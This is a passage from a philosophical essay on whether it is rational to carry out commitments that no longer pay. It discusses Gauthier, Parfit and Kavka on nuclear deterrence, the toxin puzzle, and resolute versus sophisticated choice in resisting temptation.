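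This defeats the argument from usefulness to truth, but Gauthier could still defend the Inheritance Principle by saying, for example, that rationality is supposed to help people and that his view avoids the embarrassing result that being rational can be a curse. Parfit replies that the same defense would apply to reasoning about what is true. If crazy reasoning were in someone's interests, one could avoid calling good reasoning a curse by redefining the crazy reasoning as good. Gauthier instead accepts that good reasoning about what is true can be bad for the reasoner, so he has to explain why good reasoning about what to do cannot be.

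### Nuclear retaliation

A promise-keeper who pays at least leaves someone better off, but a nation that retaliates after a nuclear attack may only add to the deaths. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent an attack only by threatening retaliation. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, delay the world's recovery, and perhaps produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

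Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and defines it by four conditions:

- The agent must probably intend to harm innocent people if he is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The harm he threatens is very large, and roughly equal to the harm of the offence or smaller.
- If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

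He also assumes that when a disaster is at stake, people should do what is most useful if people would otherwise suffer serious injustice and the act carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. So the nation is right to form the intention to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong.

This conflicts with the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks the principle seems obvious because an intention usually matters only for the acts it leads to. A deterrent intention also has its own effects on the enemy's conduct. If it deters the enemy, as the agent hopes, the agent never has occasion to act on it.

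A second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. Kavka argues that to intend something rationally, a person must be disposed to do it because of the reasons he sees for doing it, and this agent sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. He could pledge to himself to retaliate, but that would not give him a rational intention. A vengeful person could form the intention, so some people can perform right actions that a rational and good person cannot.

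Such a person might therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, perhaps by entering a re-education programme that would change his values. Kavka compares this to handing the weapons to a machine, or to somebody known for his love of revenge, except that the person who would retaliate is his own later self. Critics can object that the attempt would probably fail and that bluffing would be easier. Kavka replies that a person can bluff while he tries to change, and that even a small chance of success is worth having when the stakes are so high. By the same reasoning, someone who is already vengeful might do wrong by reforming.

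Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliation could be rational. As MacIntosh presents the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier holds that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and that it is rational to intend to retaliate because the intention prevents attacks, so retaliation must be rational. Kavka relies on a very similar link between intention and act, but argues that because the agent has conclusive reasons not to retaliate, he cannot rationally intend to. The link alone does not show which of them is right. MacIntosh remarks that Gauthier, on this reading, seems to infer that something is true because it would be useful if it were.

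In a better version, the nation can carry out its policy after an attack without reconsidering it. When it adopted the policy, it had already considered that deterrence might fail. The attack therefore gives it no new information about the policy's harms, and in Gauthier's view, weighing them again would count them twice.

Vorobej's *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986) considers cases in which the rival would like to attack if it could avoid retaliation, and the defending nation wants above all not to be attacked. In MacIntosh's account of the objection, Vorobej grants for the sake of argument that a rational agent acts on whichever disposition is best to have. Before an attack, the best disposition is to retaliate, but afterwards it is not to retaliate. A nation that applies Gauthier's standard throughout will therefore change its disposition and hold back. Because it can foresee this, it cannot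 rationally intend to retaliate in the first place. MacIntosh accepts this objection and rejects the charge of double counting. The nation may have foreseen the harm of retaliating when it chose its policy, but at that point a disposition to retaliate could still prevent the attack, whereas after the attack it can only add to the harm.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, rejects Gauthier's inference more directly. He treats forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow as separate actions, and argues that in a truly paradoxical case the nation should form the intention but should not retaliate. Gauthier objected that someone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis answers that he is making different judgements about different things. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sides with Gauthier, arguing that carrying out a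 legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

Parfit denies that the policy requires retaliation. If the policy succeeds, nobody retaliates, so retaliation cannot be necessary to its success. The driver does pay, but his payment is also only a side effect of his disposition. If the arrangement was good for him on the whole and had needed his payment to succeed, paying could not have been bad for him. Someone can want the driver to have the disposition, knowing it will lead him to pay, and still think paying is irrational.

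This answers Gauthier's charge of inconsistency, but it is an awkward way for the driver to think about his own conduct. A factory owner can regret smoke as a side effect without deciding each time whether the chimney should release it, but the driver has to decide whether to hand over the money. To regard the payment as a mere side effect, he has to look at himself from outside, as Kavka's agent does when he enrols in a programme to change his own values.

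Lewis also considers how to judge the people who would launch the missiles. If deterrence were paradoxical, they would have protected their country by forming the intention to retaliate, and they would now be ready to massacre millions for revenge alone. Lewis thinks they would be a mixture of good and evil, and that only a judge at the Last Judgement needs a single verdict on them.

Lewis does not believe that actual nuclear deterrence is like this. After an attack, a commander would not know how much was left, what the enemy still had, or whether his country could survive. He could never know that a counterattack would be useless, and it might be the only way to save something. His intention can therefore be to retaliate only if doing so would be right, and Lewis thinks this is frightening enough to deter anyone. Kavka, too, expects few real cases to meet his conditions, because bluffing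 usually has a good chance of working. The paradoxical case matters mainly as a test of principles.

Gauthier noted in *Assure and Threaten* that he was sometimes departing significantly from his 1984 paper. According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), the earlier theory makes it rational to carry out threats, while the later one makes it rational only to honour assurances. A natural reason for the difference is that a man who carries out a failed threat, unlike the driver who pays, is usually worse off than if he had said nothing.

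### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks both sides have wrongly assumed that the agent's preferences stay the same. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) asks what a constrained maximizer's disposition consists of. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion implanted by a hypnotist, that makes him cooperate whatever he wants at the time. His cooperation would then be neither free nor rational. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people like himself. He then acts rationally, but only because cooperating now gives him what he most wants, so he is no longer constraining himself. MacIntosh prefers this account and gives up the idea of constraint.

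MacIntosh proposes that a person should acquire whichever preferences would best serve his current ones, and then act on the new ones. The driver would come to prefer keeping his word to saving 100. A nation that hates harm would come to want to retaliate if a rival attacked. MacIntosh defines a rational choice as one that best satisfies the rational preferences a person has when he chooses. A set of preferences is rational if having a different set would not satisfy it better.

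A change in the driver's preferences solves the problem that Vorobej raised. If he acquires a disposition but keeps his old preferences, he has a reason to get rid of the disposition when he reaches home. He has no such reason if he has come to care more about keeping his word, because losing that concern would lead him to break his promise, which he does not want to do.

MacIntosh shows that the new preferences have to be chosen carefully. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma come to like mutual cooperation best, valuing it at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and cooperating alone at 10. If each thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25, so neither has a reason to choose one over the other. MacIntosh therefore proposes a preference for cooperating with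 people who have the same sort of preference and defecting against unconditional cooperators and defectors. Two people with this preference have reason to cooperate even if they choose in secret.

Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote. If forming an intention means giving oneself a desire to carry it out, then carrying it out satisfies a desire. But if the new desire fits badly with the person's other desires, Lewis thinks that satisfying it is rational only in a minimal sense. This objection is strong in the nuclear case, where the nation would have to want retaliation while still caring about the people it would kill. If the nation stopped caring about them, it would have given up the aim that led it to adopt the threat. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, discusses a related criticism, that no truly moral agent could understand what retaliation involves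 and still be willing to do it. Lewis's objection is much weaker in the driver's case, because wanting to keep one's word fits well with most of what people want.

Changing preferences also does less to help a follower of S. If the best life for someone is the happiest one, as Kate believes, what is best for the driver need not change when his preferences do. He may be glad to pay, but paying still leaves him worse off, unless breaking his word would now make him unhappy enough to offset what he would gain by not paying. MacIntosh's solution works best on the view that being rational means satisfying one's present preferences, which Parfit notes is Gauthier's official view.

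### What each side still has to explain

Gauthier has to explain why a past benefit should count in favour of an act that can no longer affect it. In his 1984 paper, he said that a nation whose threat has failed should still carry it out because the expected value of its policy had depended on its willingness to do so. Parfit accepts that the value had depended on this willingness, but asks why the nation should carry out the threat now. Refusing to reconsider may be part of an answer, but Gauthier would have to show that the refusal is still reasonable at the moment of action, and not merely that the disposition to refuse was useful.

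One difficulty for MacIntosh is explaining how anyone comes to want something because wanting it would be useful. Someone who sees only a practical advantage in wanting revenge does not start to want it just because he sees that advantage. Even if people could change their preferences this way, MacIntosh's test for rational preferences seems too easy to pass. A man who wants revenge above everything could pass it if wanting revenge so much makes him more likely to get it.

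Parfit and Lewis give the most convincing account of the acts themselves, because they do not have to defend dying over a coconut or bombing innocent people to no purpose. They have more difficulty with intentions. If Kavka is right, a clear-headed driver who thinks it would be irrational to pay cannot rationally intend to pay, and would need hypnosis or some other indirect method to become trustworthy. Yet ordinary people promise to pay, mean it, and pay without such methods. Either they are all a little irrational, or S leaves out a reason they see to keep their word.

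## Can a rational agent intend to drink Kavka's toxin?

In earlier work on deterrence, Kavka argued that a clear-headed person cannot rationally intend an act that he sees conclusive reasons against. His 1983 toxin puzzle tests a similar claim in a case where there is no one to deter or persuade.

An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay her a million dollars by ten tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and she is certain the scanner is reliable. She does not have to drink the toxin to receive the money, and she is free to change her mind after she is paid.

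If she still plans at midnight to take the million and leave the toxin alone, as she first thought she could, she does not intend to drink. Kavka says that at most she intends to intend to drink.

Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she bind herself. She could promise someone who would never release her that she will drink the toxin. She could also arrange for her least favourite political party to get all her assets, or even for a hitman to kill her, if she fails to drink it. Each arrangement would give her a reason to drink, but her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract excludes them all, along with hypnosis and forgetting the main facts. A promise to herself would help only if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, and she does not. Nor can she persuade herself that drinking somehow brings the money, because she is the first person to receive the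 offer or, in Kavka's alternative version, because past winners drank less often than past losers.

### The argument that she cannot win

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning as a numbered argument. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Whether she gets the money does not depend on what she does in the afternoon.
2. So in the afternoon she will have no good reason to drink.
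3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
4. At midnight she knows all this.
5. Nobody can intend to do something that she rightly believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So she cannot intend at midnight to drink the toxin, and she cannot win the money.

Kavka is slightly more cautious, saying that the agent cannot form the intention or would find it extremely difficult to do so. He draws one conclusion about intentions and another about reasons.

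Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. On this view, people have only partial control over what they intend, because their reasons for action limit their intentions much as their evidence limits their beliefs. The agent therefore cannot form the intention just by giving herself a silent command at midnight.

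Kavka also concludes that someone who has every reason to intend an act but no reason to do it must fall short of rationality in some way. People judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act is rational. These judgements usually agree, but here they conflict. The person offered the money may act irrationally, fail to form an intention that it would be rational to have, or lose some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can have the money without drinking the toxin. Kavka had said much the same about deterrence, but a nation may never have to act on its threat, whereas the afternoon set for drinking the toxin is certain to come.

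### Is drinking part of the best plan?

Gauthier and Edward McClennen, a philosopher of rational choice, reject the step from premise 1 to premise 2. They accept that drinking cannot affect the payment, but think drinking can still be rational as the last part of a plan that leaves the agent better off. Suppose the recipient would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness.

| Course | Result | Can she adopt it as a plan at midnight? |
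|---|---|---|
| Does not intend to drink, and does not drink | 0 | Yes |
| Intends to drink, and drinks | $990,000 | Yes, according to Gauthier |
| Intends to drink, then does not | $1,000,000 | No |

She may change her mind after she has been paid and end up with the full million. But Gauthier thinks she cannot choose this as a plan, because anyone who plans at midnight not to drink lacks the intention. Of the plans she can choose, intending to drink and then drinking is much the better. Once she has adopted it, he argues, she has reason to abandon it only if she comes to expect that carrying it out will leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it. In the afternoon she can still expect to be $990,000 ahead if she drinks, so she should drink. Gilbert Harman also discussed whether she will have any reason to drink, in a 1998 volume of essays for Kavka, and Levy counts him among those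 who think that drinking is rational.

A formal model helps to locate the disagreement. Standard decision theory has no place for the act of forming an intention, so van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, add it to the decision tree as a move of its own. Write →*a* for forming the intention to do *a*. They then place two requirements on an ideal agent who knows everything relevant about her situation:

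- **Payoff:** she intends only a plan that has the highest expected payoff.
- **Consistency:** if her plan includes →*a*, and she will later be able to do *a*, then her plan also includes doing *a*.

In the toxin case, the payoff requirement selects (→drink, don't drink), which is worth $1,000,000. The consistency requirement excludes that plan and, if she forms the intention, allows only (→drink, drink). No plan meets both requirements. Van Hees and Roy prove that the same conflict can arise in any decision tree in which someone can form an intention to do *a* and later has a choice between *a* and something else. Some set of payoffs for the tree will always produce the conflict, though the proof does not show that such payoffs are common.

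The model does not settle whether Gauthier or Kavka is right. A person will agree with Gauthier if she first discards the inconsistent plans and then picks the most profitable of the rest, but with Kavka if she first works out what she would do in the afternoon and then asks what she can intend at midnight.

Levy agrees with Gauthier that intending to drink would be rational, since it earns a million dollars, but denies that this makes it rational to drink. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with that of having no such plan. Levy argues that we should judge drinking the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and not drinking is clearly better. Gauthier cannot reply that a rational plan must have rational parts, because Levy disputes that. Gauthier could argue instead that people who carry out their best plans do better over time than people who always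 choose the best act. Levy replies that this may be true even if some acts in those plans are irrational.

Levy's appeal to parity only shifts the burden of proof. Gauthier could still have a reason for judging plans by their outcomes and acts by the plans they belong to, but Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work. Parfit found the same gap between a useful disposition and the acts that come from it.

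Michael Bratman, whose planning theory treats intentions as parts of larger plans, uses regret to judge whether drinking the toxin in the afternoon would be rational. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) reports that Bratman allows people to form an intention partly for the benefits of having it, provided they expect it to be rational to carry it out. Bratman adds that a planner should not expect to regret having stood by the intention. The recipient can foresee that if she drinks the toxin, tomorrow evening she will be ill, will have money she would have had anyway, and will wish she had not drunk it. Bratman therefore accepts premise 2 and replaces premise 5 with a claim about what people can *rationally* intend. *Reasons to Intend* (Heuer 2018) instead groups him with McClennen, as someone who tries to show that the intention can be rational, but the regret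 condition makes that reading hard to accept in the toxin case.

Whether the recipient has anything to regret depends on the comparison she makes. She has lost a day compared with not drinking, but gained $990,000 compared with never having formed the plan. Gauthier would tell her to make the second comparison. Bratman chooses the first, which seems more natural because, when she held the vial, she had already formed the plan and could decide only whether to drink.

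### Can an intention supply a reason?

Gauthier would have a better answer if forming an intention could itself give a person a reason to act. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, begins with an example from Howard Sobel that resembles the toxin puzzle with tiny stakes. Someone offers you a nickel now if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and he does not care whether you hand it over. Mintoff thinks a rational person could form this intention and take the nickel. Before the intention, handing over the pencil was a pointless minor bother. But rational people do not intend irrational acts, so Mintoff concludes that the intention must somehow have made the act rational.

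One explanation is that the intention removes the alternatives to drinking. Sobel suggested that a person might decide so firmly that she could not do otherwise, as if she had handcuffed herself to a stove to avoid answering the door. Mintoff replies that a woman in handcuffs may still want to answer the door and can't reconsider, so her condition is not an intention. The power to make irrevocable decisions would be useful to someone facing the toxin, but that doesn't show that rationality provides it, since having only true beliefs would also be useful and nobody thinks rationality guarantees that.

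Another explanation is that people want to be steadfast, and this desire gives them a reason to do what they intended. Mintoff imagines choosing between two equally good routes to San Francisco and then learning that a new section of road makes the other route slightly more convenient. If changing the plan has no drawbacks, he should change it. But this account implies that if his desire to be steadfast outweighs the small gain in convenience, he should keep to a decision he would not have made with the new information.

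Mintoff also sets aside theories on which an intention is just a kind of desire. That leaves Gauthier's view that commitments are reasons in their own right, but Mintoff puts off defending it. He also grants that it seems impossible to intend to drink the toxin while remaining able to revoke the intention, because a rational person would revoke it once she had the money and would foresee this at midnight. So even if he is right about the pencil, premise 2 may still be true of the toxin.

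### What stops her from intending to drink?

Philosophers who accept the first four premises still disagree about why she cannot form the intention. Many begin by distinguishing two kinds of reason. An *object-given* reason for an intention comes from the intended act. Thirst, for example, is an object-given reason to intend to drink water. A *state-given* reason, such as the million dollars, comes from the benefit of having the intention, whatever the merits of the act.

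Heuer compares this with belief. If believing something would improve your chances of getting an attractive job, that may be a reason for having the belief, but you cannot simply adopt the belief for that reason. Some philosophers, including Nishi Shah, conclude that only reasons for acting are reasons for intending. The million would then be a reason for the recipient to *cause* herself to intend to drink, for example by hiring a hypnotist, but not for intending to drink. This makes sense of the billionaire's rules, which exclude the indirect methods by which she could respond to a reason of that kind.

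But reclassifying the million does not by itself explain why she cannot form the intention. Heuer points out that someone who mistakenly believed such a benefit was a reason for intending would be no more able to respond to it directly. Rudy-Hiller adds that people do seem to form some intentions for the benefits of having them. For example, someone may decide today which of two things to do next week so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with important work, though she presumably also has reasons for whichever option she picks. This suggests a compromise, which Rudy-Hiller attributes to Kavka: people can take the benefits of an intention into account unless they believe they will have no reason to do the act.

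In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) tries to refute this compromise with an imagined man, Ted, who wins the money. An evil genius will trick Ted into drinking any non-lethal liquid toxin near him unless the genius knows that Ted is going to drink it intentionally. Ted does not mind whether he drinks it intentionally. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, which he does only for a reason. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he will be ill tomorrow in any case, so he may as well intend to drink and be paid for it. He settles on drinking the toxin in a milk shake at 12:01. Tomorrow he will have no reason to drink, but he will have no reason to abandon the intention either, since abandoning it would not spare him the illness.

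Mele argues that Ted can intend to drink the toxin even though he is certain to drink it anyway, because he still controls whether he drinks it intentionally. Rudy-Hiller supports this with a more realistic case, in which a woman with Tourette syndrome feels that she will start cursing within a minute and decides to curse at once, perhaps to gain a sense of control.

According to Mele, the rest of us see no reason to drink, so we are convinced that we will not even try, and nobody can intend an act while convinced of that. Rudy-Hiller thinks this conviction itself needs explaining. In his view, a person cannot intend an act if she believes she will have no *motivating* reason that would explain her doing it intentionally. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, whether or not it justifies the act. Weak-willed people can intend things they think unjustified, because they still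 understand what would move them. Rudy-Hiller argues that Ted's motivating reason is simply that he has the intention and no reason to revoke it.

| Belief that might prevent the intention | Ordinary recipient | Ted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing will justify drinking | Has this belief | Has this belief and still wins |
| I will not even try to drink | Has this belief | Does not |
| No motive will explain my drinking intentionally | Has this belief | Does not |

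Ted's case cannot decide between Mele and Rudy-Hiller, because he lacks both of the beliefs that they think would stop him. Rudy-Hiller's account also leaves it unclear why, if an intention can serve as its own motive, an ordinary recipient could not expect to drink tomorrow simply because she intended to. The obvious answer is that she, unlike Ted, will have a good reason to drop the intention. But then the important difference is whether the intention can be expected to last, and its role as a motive explains little.

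The case of Ted may also refute only part of Kavka's argument. Premise 5 concerns acts that a person has no reason to do *and* a substantial reason not to do, and Kavka included a similar qualification. Mele allows that, on one conception of reasons, Ted has no reason to avoid the toxin because he cannot avoid it. On that conception, the case shows that someone can intend an act that he has no reason to do, but it does not refute premise 5.

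Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, restates the puzzle in a way that fits this result. She rejects three standard explanations: that state-given reasons are not real reasons for intending, that people must see a reason for the act, and that they must believe they will do it. People can intend acts they have reasons against. She thinks that, given a state-given reason, they can also intend acts they have no particular reason to do. The puzzle for her is why a state-given reason does not enable them to intend an act they have reasons against.

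A likely explanation is that an intention has to last until the time for action. When the time comes to hand over the pencil, you already have the nickel, but the bother is so slight that you may have little reason to change your mind. With the toxin, you know that by the afternoon the million will no longer depend on your intention, while the pain will still be a reason to drop it. If this is right, intending an act should get harder as the act gets more burdensome, and there may be no sharp line between the pencil and the toxin.

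### The toxin and the stranded driver

If only a person's own good can be a reason, premise 2 applies equally to the stranded driver at his door and the recipient with her vial.

But the driver made a promise to someone else. The stranger took him home because of it and has a claim to the 100, so the driver would wrong him by keeping the money. The billionaire has no such claim. He offered to pay for an intention, got it at midnight, and said from the start that she need not drink, so she wrongs nobody if she pours the toxin away.

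Levy argues that even if she breaks a promise to herself by not drinking, she has no moral obligation to keep it, because she made it for her own profit, has already gained what she wanted, and hurts nobody by abandoning it. If she has a practical obligation to serve her own interests, she meets it better by not drinking.

Kavka's list of forbidden arrangements fits this contrast. He includes a promise to another person, along with the hitman, because it would give her an independent incentive to drink. This suggests how ordinary people can promise to pay, mean it, and then pay without a hypnotist. They regard the stranger's claim as a reason to pay that will still apply when they get home, so premise 2 is not true of them.

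The same explanation weakens another example Mintoff uses to show that an intention can make an act rational, in which you accept thirty dollars in advance to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks. Your agreement gives him a claim to have his lawn mowed, and that claim may be your reason for mowing it. A follower of S cannot explain promises this way unless wronging someone would make his own life worse. Gauthier's account of the driver does not need the stranger's claim, because it relies only on the value of the plan. But he then also has to say that the recipient should make herself ill when it does nobody any good.

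## Can a resolution hold when nothing outside enforces it?

Keeping a resolution against temptation, unlike drinking the toxin, serves the aim for which the person formed it. Suppose a woman is deciding in the morning whether to go to a party that evening. She most wants to go and stay sober, but she would rather stay at home than go and get drunk. She knows she will want to drink once she is there. She has promised nobody anything, and nobody will stop her.

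### Three ways to choose

She first chooses whether to stay home or go to the party, and if she goes, she then chooses whether to drink. The table ranks the three possible evenings by her preferences in the morning and by those she will have at the party.

| Evening | Value to her in the morning | Value to her at the party |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 7 | 3 |
| Go and stay sober | 10 | 6 |
| Go and drink | 4 | 8 |

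A naive chooser picks the plan she now likes best and assumes she will follow it. She goes to the party meaning to stay sober, drinks, and ends up with an evening worth 4 by the standard she held that morning. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice. She predicts she would drink, so she values going at 4 and stays at home for 7. A resolute chooser goes, refuses the drinks because that was the best plan, and gets 10. The economists Robert Strotz, in 1956, and Peter Hammond, in 1976, wrote about naive and sophisticated choice, and McClennen later made the case for resolute choice.

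The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* finds the same structure in the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and ends up staying on the sirens' island. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and reaches home after some humiliation, which corresponds to the 3 points the woman gives up by staying at home.

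A sophisticated chooser can allow for the chance that she will keep her resolution. If she thinks she would stay sober with probability *q*, going to the party is worth 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is more than 7 when *q* is above 0.5. So she can go if she has good evidence of her own resolve. Philosophers dispute whether it is rational for her to stay sober once she is there and prefers to drink.

Many people seem to choose resolutely, at least with money. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione classified subjects by how they allocated a sum of money, and found that most were resolute, a significant minority sophisticated, and few naive. But *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports slightly more naive subjects than resolute ones, and hardly any sophisticated. The results of the two experiments differ too much to show how common each type is, and people may choose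 differently when the choice is about drink.

### Should she choose as if she had just arrived?

The dispute is about separability, the principle that the right choice at any later point is the one the agent would make if she had started there, with the same options and preferences but no earlier plan. A woman with these evening preferences and no earlier plan would drink. The sophisticated chooser accepts separability and uses it to predict what she will do. The resolute chooser rejects it because she thinks her plan affects what she should do.

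McClennen argues for resolute choice on the ground that it gives better results. The resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one by both the woman's morning preferences (10 to 7) and her evening preferences (6 to 3). The sophisticated chooser therefore gets an evening that she considers, at both times, worse than one she could have had. In a passage on the toxin that Bratman quotes in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), McClennen treats such cases as failures of coordination between a person's present and future selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised by Chrisoula Andreou in 2025), McClennen and Gauthier think being rational means following whichever way of deliberating best serves one's concerns, even if it does not always select the best act.

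The coordination argument works only if the woman prefers, as she does in the evening figures, a party without alcohol to being at home. If she would find such a party so tedious that she would rather be at home, the resolute plan would serve her morning preferences at the expense of her evening ones.

The argument has a gap even with the figures in the table. When someone offers her a drink, she can no longer spend the evening at home, so she cannot lose her advantage over the sophisticated chooser by accepting. In the morning she gave drinking a value of 4, but she no longer does, and she is now choosing between 6 and 8. McClennen has shown that being resolute is useful, but being trustworthy was also useful to the stranded driver, and Parfit denied that this made it rational to pay.

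*Decision Theory* also objects that it is unclear what choosing against one's own preferences would mean. If the woman cares about keeping to her plans, that concern should already be part of her preferences at the party, and she may then prefer to stay sober. If she is unable to drink, she does not really have a choice. Either way, resolute choice would not be a separate way of choosing. The objection assumes that a person's preferences already include everything that counts for or against an act. Bratman and the philosopher Richard Holton deny this because they think intentions have a role of their own.

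In his own summary, in the chapter *Connections* of his 1990 book, McClennen presents resolute choice as the solution to a more specific problem, which does not involve temptation and arises for people whose attitudes to risk do not fit standard expected utility theory. Suppose someone holds one of a hundred lottery tickets. Tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. If hers is between 1 and 34, she can take $2,400 or a gamble that pays $2,500 unless she has ticket 1. Before she knows her number, she compares a 34% chance of $2,400 with a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people would plan to gamble. Once she learns that her ticket is below 35, she compares a certain $2,400 with a 97% chance of $2,500, and many people would now take the certain money.

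Her tastes have not changed, so she has some basis for saying that her plan already expressed what she wanted. The woman at the party cannot say this, because her tastes have changed. *Decision Theory* holds that resolute choice does not differ from sophisticated choice for Ulysses, for the same reason. Anyone defending the resolute woman has to explain why her morning preferences should prevail over her evening ones.

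### Bratman on habits and regret

Bratman's explanation of why plans should be stable begins with people's limited time to deliberate and their need to coordinate with others and with themselves over time. If they reconsidered their plans whenever anything changed, planning would be of little use.

In one of his examples, someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she thought it over, she might rationally choose the concert. But thinking it over takes time and may upset other plans she has made around the theatre. If the concert would be better by 5 but replanning the evening would leave her worse off by 8, she does better to buy the ticket.

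A woman who has decided to go to the theatre cannot work out every time whether a decision is worth reconsidering, because working that out also takes time and effort. Bratman says that people rely instead on habits of reconsidering some things and not others. He judges these habits by their long-term effects, including how willing they make others to plan things with the person. If the woman's habits are good enough by this standard and her decision was reasonable, it is reasonable for her to go without reconsidering, even if reconsidering would have changed her mind.

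This does not help much at the party, where the woman can see at once what she prefers. For temptation, Bratman relies on the test of foreseen regret that he also applies to the toxin. Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* describes his case of Ann, who likes one beer with dinner and then a good book. After the first beer she prefers a second, which would leave her unable to concentrate, but after dinner she will prefer the book again. She will be glad if she keeps to one beer and will regret it if she drinks another. When both are true, Bratman thinks a person should normally keep to her plan despite her present preference.

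The party plan also passes if the woman will return to her morning preferences the next day. Drinking the toxin fails. Paying the stranger also fails if the driver cares only about his own good, because he will later wish he had kept his 100.

Bratman's test thus explains why the morning's preferences can prevail, but only when those preferences return. If Ulysses stayed on the island and remained happy there, he would never regret it, and the test would not tell him to sail on. In *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, Holton (2009) gives another counterexample. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows lifelong devotion to whichever of them he is with, until neither trusts him. He ought to commit to one of them and keep to it. But if he is contented by nature, he will not regret abandoning his commitment, and if he is discontented, he will not be glad that he kept it. Either way, his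 plan fails the test, though it is a good plan. Foreseen regret may therefore be evidence that giving in would be a mistake, but a resolution can be reasonable without it.

*Dynamic Choice* reports that Bratman's more recent work moves away from the idea that a rational person may have to act against her present preferences. He suggests that when she ought to keep to her plan, she may be under rational pressure to change those preferences. The woman at the party would then stay sober because she had come to prefer staying sober, much as MacIntosh's driver comes to prefer keeping his word.

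### Holton on leaving the question closed

Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, calls someone weak-willed if she unreasonably gives up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. But keeping a resolution can also be unreasonable. A man who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and is desperate for water after one, is merely stubborn if he continues.

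Holton considers a young, healthy smoker who would benefit from giving up soon. She has no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but she apparently does if she has resolved to stop today. Her resolution seems to give her that reason, although, as Bratman objects, people cannot give themselves a reason to do something just by intending to do it.

Holton replies by distinguishing reconsidering a resolution from revising it. The smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when the desire it was meant to defeat prompts her to do so. If she does reopen it, her earlier resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may rationally decide to smoke. So it can be rational for her not to reconsider, even if it would be rational to give in once she did. But it would be irrational to reconsider, conclude that she should smoke,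 and then refuse the cigarette.

An example from Holton's *Strength of Will* notes shows how a resolution can hold without outside enforcement. A captain knows only that an attack is coming from somewhere within an arc of 30 degrees. He could calculate the attacker's position and fire a single missile, but he expects more attacks and needs his attention for them, so he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If he reconsidered at that moment, he would locate the attacker and fire one missile, but it is still rational for him not to reconsider.

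The captain saves time, however, while the woman at the party would save almost none by refusing to think about a drink. Her refusal instead keeps her from deciding while tempted, so the comparison works only if temptation makes her judgement worse. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) treats temptation as a disagreement with one's own past judgement. If she thought this morning that she should not drink and now thinks that she should, the disagreement is a reason to doubt what she thinks now. This could justify her in staying sober even after she has reconsidered. It would not help if she still agreed with her earlier judgement and simply wanted a drink.

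Another objection to Holton is that it is unclear how a resolution can work at all. In his later account, a resolution pairs an intention to act with a second intention not to let temptation change one's mind. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues that the second intention is just as vulnerable to temptation. A woman who can talk herself into one drink can also talk herself into reconsidering just this once. Holton's best answer is in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, where he says that people avoid reconsidering because of deeply ingrained habits. Someone who is deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. Relying on habit makes resolve less mysterious, but a resolution may not hold if the person has never formed the habit. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticizes both Holton and Bratman, and argues that someone who forms an intention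 expects the story through which she understands what she is doing to keep her acting on it later.

Holton extends his account to exchanges of favours. He thinks people should develop a tendency not to reconsider once the other person has done his part, and should let others see that they have it. This also seems to be morally required, since we would think less of a man who paid only after checking whether he could gain by refusing. A driver with this tendency would pay the stranger without consulting S. Holton sees nothing irrational in that, though his account gives the driver no new reason to pay if he does reconsider.

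### Three grounds for reopening

Someone at a party who wants to abandon her plan can usually point to something that has changed since the morning, and it matters a great deal what has changed.

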